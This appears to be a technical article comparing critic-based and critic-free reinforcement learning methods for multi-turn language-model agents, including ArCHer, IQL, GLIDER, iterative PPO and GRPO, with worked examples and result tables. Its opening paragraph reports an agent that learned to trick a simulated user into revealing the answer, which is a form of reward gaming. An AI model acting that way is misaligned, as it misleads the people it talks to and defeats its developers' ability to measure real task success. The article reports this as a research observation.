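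An accurate critic doesn't help if the environment is faulty. In a game where the agent must guess the user's home city, the agent learned to trick the simulated user into naming it. Zhou and colleagues replaced such answers with a fixed refusal. In a later sample run, the simulated user denies being from London, then says yes when the agent repeats the question in a garbled form. The game doesn't end, and the agent keeps repeating the question. Zhou and colleagues attribute such breakdowns to the simulated user's unreliable free-form answers.

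The stored data also have to include rare replies that strongly affect a turn's value. Suppose a tool call is worth 1 in 99% of cases and −200 in the other 1%, when it destroys a customer's data. Its average value is about −1. A sample of 100 stored calls has a 37% chance of containing no such accident, and the critic would then value the call at 1. Zhou and colleagues' theory limits how much more often the current policy may visit a history and turn than that pair appears in the stored data. Even within that limit, estimating the effect of a rare reply takes a lot of data.

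ArCHer can learn from old turns because the reply depends on the history and the turn, not on which policy wrote the turn. This assumes that $P$ stays fixed, so replies from a discontinued simulated user would make the critic less accurate. How the model continues after the reply does change with the policy, and the second loss accounts for this by sampling turns from the current policy. When Zhou and colleagues instead fitted the critic to the total reward that each run went on to collect, it learned faster at first but then improved unreliably, even though they kept data from only the three latest policies. Training was unstable when the store held only the 48 most recent games.

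### How optimism can return through the critic

None of ArCHer's three losses distorts the environment's probabilities. But methods often use a critic to pick the best action, and picking the highest of several noisy estimates favours those with positive errors. CHAI, an earlier dialogue method, samples five candidate turns from a frozen model and chooses the one with the highest estimated value. If all five are equally good and the errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is too high by 1.16 on average. A backup that uses this maximum carries the overestimate into the previous turn's value.

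Random replies make this worse, especially for gambles. For example, one turn may be safe and known to be worth 0, while another is a gamble whose outcomes also average 0 but have a standard deviation of 3. With four recorded outcomes, the gamble's estimated value has a standard error of 1.5, and the larger of the two turns' estimates averages about 0.60. With 400 outcomes, that average falls to 0.06. More data therefore removes this kind of optimism, but the tilted backup remains optimistic even with unlimited data.

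ArCHer reduces the problem by training two copies of $Q$ and $V$ and using the smaller estimates to compute the advantage. In the example with five candidates, taking the smaller of two independent estimates for each candidate would cut the excess from 1.16 to about 0.38. ArCHer's two copies share an underlying language model, so their errors are probably correlated and the benefit is smaller.

A lasting form of optimism comes from fitting an upper expectile to sampled outcomes. An expectile is a kind of lopsided average. The $\tau$-expectile of a random quantity $X$ is the number $m$ that minimises

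$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\,\big|\tau - \mathbf{1}\{X < m\}\big|\,(X - m)^2\Big].$$

At $\tau = 0.5$, the expectile $m$ is the ordinary mean. At $\tau = 0.9$, outcomes above $m$ count nine times as much as those below it, which pulls $m$ towards the best outcomes. For the risky action worth 5 with probability 0.2 and 0 otherwise, the 0.9-expectile is 3.46, close to its tilted value of 3.42 at $\beta = 1$. An upper quantile is even worse here, as the 90th percentile is 5. The safe action is worth 2, so the risky action would rank first for any $\tau$ above about 0.73.

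Expectiles are nevertheless useful in offline training, which uses a fixed set of recorded runs. The critic should then value a history by the best turns in the data, without searching over untried turns. Implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine introduced in 2021, does this with two fits. It first fits $Q$ to each turn's reward plus the next value by squared error, which averages over the replies, as in ArCHer's first loss. It then fits $V$ to an upper expectile of $Q$ across the model's turns, so the lopsided average applies only to what the model can choose.

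The table compares this with an expectile fitted directly to outcomes in the safe/risky example, where the recorded policy chose each action half the time. The best achievable average is 2.

| $\tau$ | Expectile of $Q$ over the two actions | Expectile over sampled outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.7 | 1.70 | 1.94 |
| 0.9 | 1.90 | 3.06 |
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 4.68 |

The middle column never exceeds 2, while the last column approaches the gamble's prize.

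The protection depends on how good the first fit is. If most histories occur only once, a large network can memorise the reply that followed each turn, and $Q$ then reflects whether that reply happened to be favourable. The expectile would then pick out the lucky cases among similar histories, much as in the last column.

ArCHer's offline variant uses IQL for its critic, so it avoids the problem in principle, but the paper's formula has two defects. It applies the lopsided weight to $V - Q$ instead of $Q - V$, which would fit a lower expectile and contradicts the paper's text. It also samples turns from the current policy, although an appendix states that the critic's update doesn't depend on that policy. Sampling new turns would require values for turns that may not be in the data, which IQL is meant to avoid.

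Zhou and colleagues also tried the expectile loss online with $\tau = 0.9$, explicitly to encourage risk-seeking. It sped up learning in a detective game but made training less stable in Twenty Questions, where the hidden word is random from the agent's perspective. They attribute the instability to biased gradients. Overvaluing lucky guesses could also explain it, though the two games differ in many other ways.

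### Weighting recorded turns by their average value

The offline actor imitates recorded turns, but gives more weight to better ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim \mathcal{D}}\left[e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\, \log \pi_\phi(a \mid s)\right].$$

This is advantage-weighted regression (AWR). It resembles imitating whole runs weighted by $e^{u/\beta}$, but the exponent contains the critic's average instead of the run's outcome. In the safe/risky example, imitating whole runs led to taking the risky action 80% of the time. With exact values and $\beta = 1$, AWR takes it 27% of the time, as the optimal policy does.

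Zhou and colleagues compared several combinations on recorded games of Twenty Questions. Each unsuccessful question costs 1, so −20 is the worst possible result.

| Critic | Actor | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| IQL | AWR | −14.1 |
| Value of the recorded policy | AWR | −14.5 |
| IQL | REINFORCE plus imitation | −15.3 |
| None | Imitating the best games | −15.4 |
| None | Imitating all games | −16.8 |
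| IQL | REINFORCE | −20.0 |

In the last row, the actor is free to leave the recorded data. It moves to turns for which the critic's estimates are unreliable, and no new games correct those estimates. Zhou and colleagues take the first two rows as evidence that the critic should aim for the best recorded turns, but the gap between those rows is only 0.4, and the paper gives no margin of error.

### ArCHer's games and the hundredfold claim

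The main experiments are online and use five tasks. In the detective game, the agent types commands to solve a murder. In Twenty Questions, it identifies one of 157 household objects, and a separate, smaller version of the task uses only 10. Guess My City has 100 cities and allows free-form questions. The fifth task is WebShop. A small language model answers the agent's questions in the guessing games. The agent is GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters.

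The baselines were CHAI, token-level PPO and filtered behaviour cloning, which imitates the top 10% of recent runs. Filtering by total reward also selects for luck, since some hidden words are easier to guess. Based on the median of three training runs, ArCHer matched the best baseline on the detective game and outperformed all of them on the other four tasks. On WebShop, it also beat GPT-3.5 with hand-written prompts.

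The paper claims that ArCHer is about 100 times as sample-efficient as existing on-policy methods, which discard their data after each update. The figure comes from one comparison, in which PPO needed more than 100,000 samples to reach an average return just above −17 and ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000. On Twenty Questions, PPO collected 2,048 games before each update, so it couldn't have improved in its first thousand games. The threshold is also low, since plain imitation reached −16.8 in the offline experiment, although the two settings may differ.

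The claim therefore reflects how well ArCHer reuses data, and is little evidence of how well its critic averages over replies. It doesn't extend to methods that also reuse data, such as CHAI, which improved faster than ArCHer at first but levelled off at a worse result. The result is also from 2024 and used very small models. The only larger test, on the version with 10 words, used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, which learned faster than GPT-2.

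### A planner above the turn

*Divide and Conquer* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds another level with GLIDER, an offline method in which a planner writes a sub-task, such as going to the kitchen, and a controller issues several commands to carry it out. The same language model serves as both, and the prompt determines which role it takes. The planner's reward for a sub-task is the sum of the task rewards collected during that sub-task. The controller gets a reward of 1 for completing the sub-task and 0 otherwise.

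The environment responds to every command, so several observations arrive during one planner action. The argument about deterministic tokens applies to the text of the sub-task and of each command, but not to the sub-task as a whole. The planner's critic has to average over both the environment's responses and the controller's behavior, and this average becomes outdated when the controller changes. For new tasks, Hu and colleagues freeze the controller, because its skills should transfer, and train only the planner online. Freezing the controller also keeps the planner's transition probabilities fixed.

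In the paper's formulas, the planner's only inputs are the task and the latest observation. Any information from earlier observations would count as chance unless the latest one repeats it.

Both levels use the same losses as offline ArCHer, but with the correct sign in the expectile. The expectile's asymmetric weight raises $V$ above the average over the policy's turns, so on its own it makes the value function more optimistic, although Hu and colleagues say it prevents too much optimism. The estimate is conservative only compared with a maximum over every possible turn, and only if the turns come from the recorded data. Their formula, like ArCHer's, samples turns from the current policy instead.

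GLIDER's ablations with Llama-3-8B support the extra level. The scores are out of 100 on unseen ScienceWorld tasks.

| Training | Without the planner | With the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 41.9 | 50.2 |
| Offline reinforcement learning only | 50.2 | 57.1 |
| Both | 53.9 | 68.3 |

The comparison with ETO is less convincing. GLIDER scored 77.4 on seen tasks and 68.3 on unseen ones, while ETO scored 57.9 and 52.3 in Hu and colleagues' run. But Song and colleagues reported 73.8 and 65.0 for ETO with the older Llama-2-7B, so much of GLIDER's lead may come from a weak baseline.

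The mixture of recorded data mattered more than any of these choices. GLIDER scored 68.3 when trained on one expert run for every two of medium quality, but 29.7 on expert runs alone, well below imitation without reinforcement learning. Hu and colleagues point out that expert runs are fairly similar. A critic that has seen only good decisions has little basis for recognising bad ones. ScienceWorld's responses appear to be repeatable, so these results are more informative about covering the model's possible actions than about covering random replies.

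### A series of single-turn problems

*ArCHer* updates the critic and actor together. *Aligning LLMs Toward Multi-Turn Conversational Outcomes Using Iterative PPO* (Jiang, Bhandari and colleagues, 2025) updates them in separate stages, as IterPO does, but uses PPO instead of GRPO to train the new policy $\pi'$ on the values $Q^\pi$ of the released policy $\pi$.

Their motivating case has two sources of randomness in each transition. A sales assistant suggests a message, and a human employee accepts, edits or ignores it. The customer then reacts to whatever the employee sent. With $m$ for the sent message and $c$ for the customer's reply,

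$$P(m, c \mid s, a) = P(m \mid s, a)\; P(c \mid s, a, m).$$

The critic has to average over both. A persuasive suggestion that employees usually reject can have a lower value than a plainer one they send.

The basic guarantee assumes an exact critic, but Jiang and colleagues also prove a version that allows for error. Let $\epsilon$ be the critic's largest error at any history and turn, and let $\delta$ be the amount by which the PPO stage falls short of its best possible result at a history. The average value of the new policy's turn there then exceeds that of the old policy's by at least

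$$\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi') - 2\epsilon - \delta.$$

If $\beta = 0.1$ and the policies diverge by 0.5, an improvement is guaranteed only if the critic's error is below 0.025, even with perfect optimisation. That is hard to achieve when the reward is a purchase or no purchase. If one suggestion leads to a purchase 5% of the time and another 6%, a company would need about 4,200 conversations with each for the gap to equal two standard errors.

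A nearly deterministic policy is also a problem because the recorded conversations contain only a few kinds of turn. Jiang and colleagues suggest varying the assistant's persona, for example its tone or use of emoji. But the conversations then come from a different policy than $\pi$, so fitting $Q^\pi$ to their outcomes no longer works. The trainer would need step-by-step backups like ArCHer's, which the method was designed to avoid.

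Jiang and colleagues claim that their method converges to an optimal policy in principle, whereas ArCHer has no such guarantee. They point out that ArCHer uses expectiles, which needn't give the optimal values. This is correct for the offline variant, whose $V$ was 1.9 instead of 2 in the example above. But ArCHer's main online version uses plain averages, and its actor also takes policy improvement steps, though with a critic that is still changing. The practical difference is stability, which their paper doesn't test experimentally.

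### Training without a critic

Group-relative methods such as GRPO don't train a critic and rely on many fresh runs to average out luck, which makes the training signal from each run noisy. If each of ten replies independently shifts the outcome with a standard deviation of 0.1, the total shift has a standard deviation of 0.32, and GRPO includes all of it in the training signal for every turn in the run. ArCHer's target for a turn includes only the shift from the next reply, plus any error in the critic's value for what follows.

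*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* compares GRPO with PPO and GiGPO. PPO here trains a token-level critic, while GiGPO has no critic but also compares actions taken at the same recurring state. The table shows how often at least one of eight attempts succeeded with the full number of turns allowed. The first number is for Qwen3-4B and the second for Qwen3-8B.

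| Task | Before training | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid navigation (FrozenLake) | 61.6 / 58.5 | 72.4 / 78.0 | 76.5 / 71.5 | 80.0 / 85.0 |
| Programming with test feedback | 48.3 / 56.8 | 59.0 / 66.5 | 58.8 / 58.7 | 55.0 / 64.8 |
| Tool calls (BFCL) | 26.4 / 37.8 | 30.2 / 45.0 | 31.3 / 43.5 | 33.4 / 48.0 |
| Database queries | 33.5 / 40.8 | 46.0 / 49.4 | 45.0 / 45.6 | 41.0 / 45.0 |

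PPO did best on navigation and tool calls with both models, and GRPO did best on the two coding tasks. Large gains evidently don't require a critic, and adding one doesn't reliably increase them.

The study also compared single actions from the models before and after GRPO training, starting both from the same histories. The trained model's action was better in only 42.8% of cases in navigation and 46.8% in programming. After a deliberately inserted mistake, the figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3%. This is plausible for a method that gives a whole run one score, since a run with a mistake and a recovery gets as much credit as a run with no mistakes. However, the programming measure undervalues exploration because it scores each program by the tests it passes immediately. A program written to expose a bug could pass few tests and still have a high $Q$.

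In navigation, where the researchers could compute exact $Q$-values, using them as rewards for each step largely removed the trained model's weakness when it had few turns. On tool calls, where exact values are unavailable, neither PPO's learned critic nor GiGPO's comparisons did much better than GRPO under a tight turn limit. BudgetMix, a simpler remedy, leaves the rewards unchanged and varies the number of turns allowed during training. It raised success by an average of 7.5 points when the agent had only a quarter of the usual turns.

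These comparisons don't include a turn-level critic, and the navigation task is deterministic, so they don't show which approach handles random replies better. The same task could test this directly if each move had some chance of slipping sideways. Exact $Q$-values would still be computable, and researchers could compare ArCHer with GRPO as slips become more frequent.
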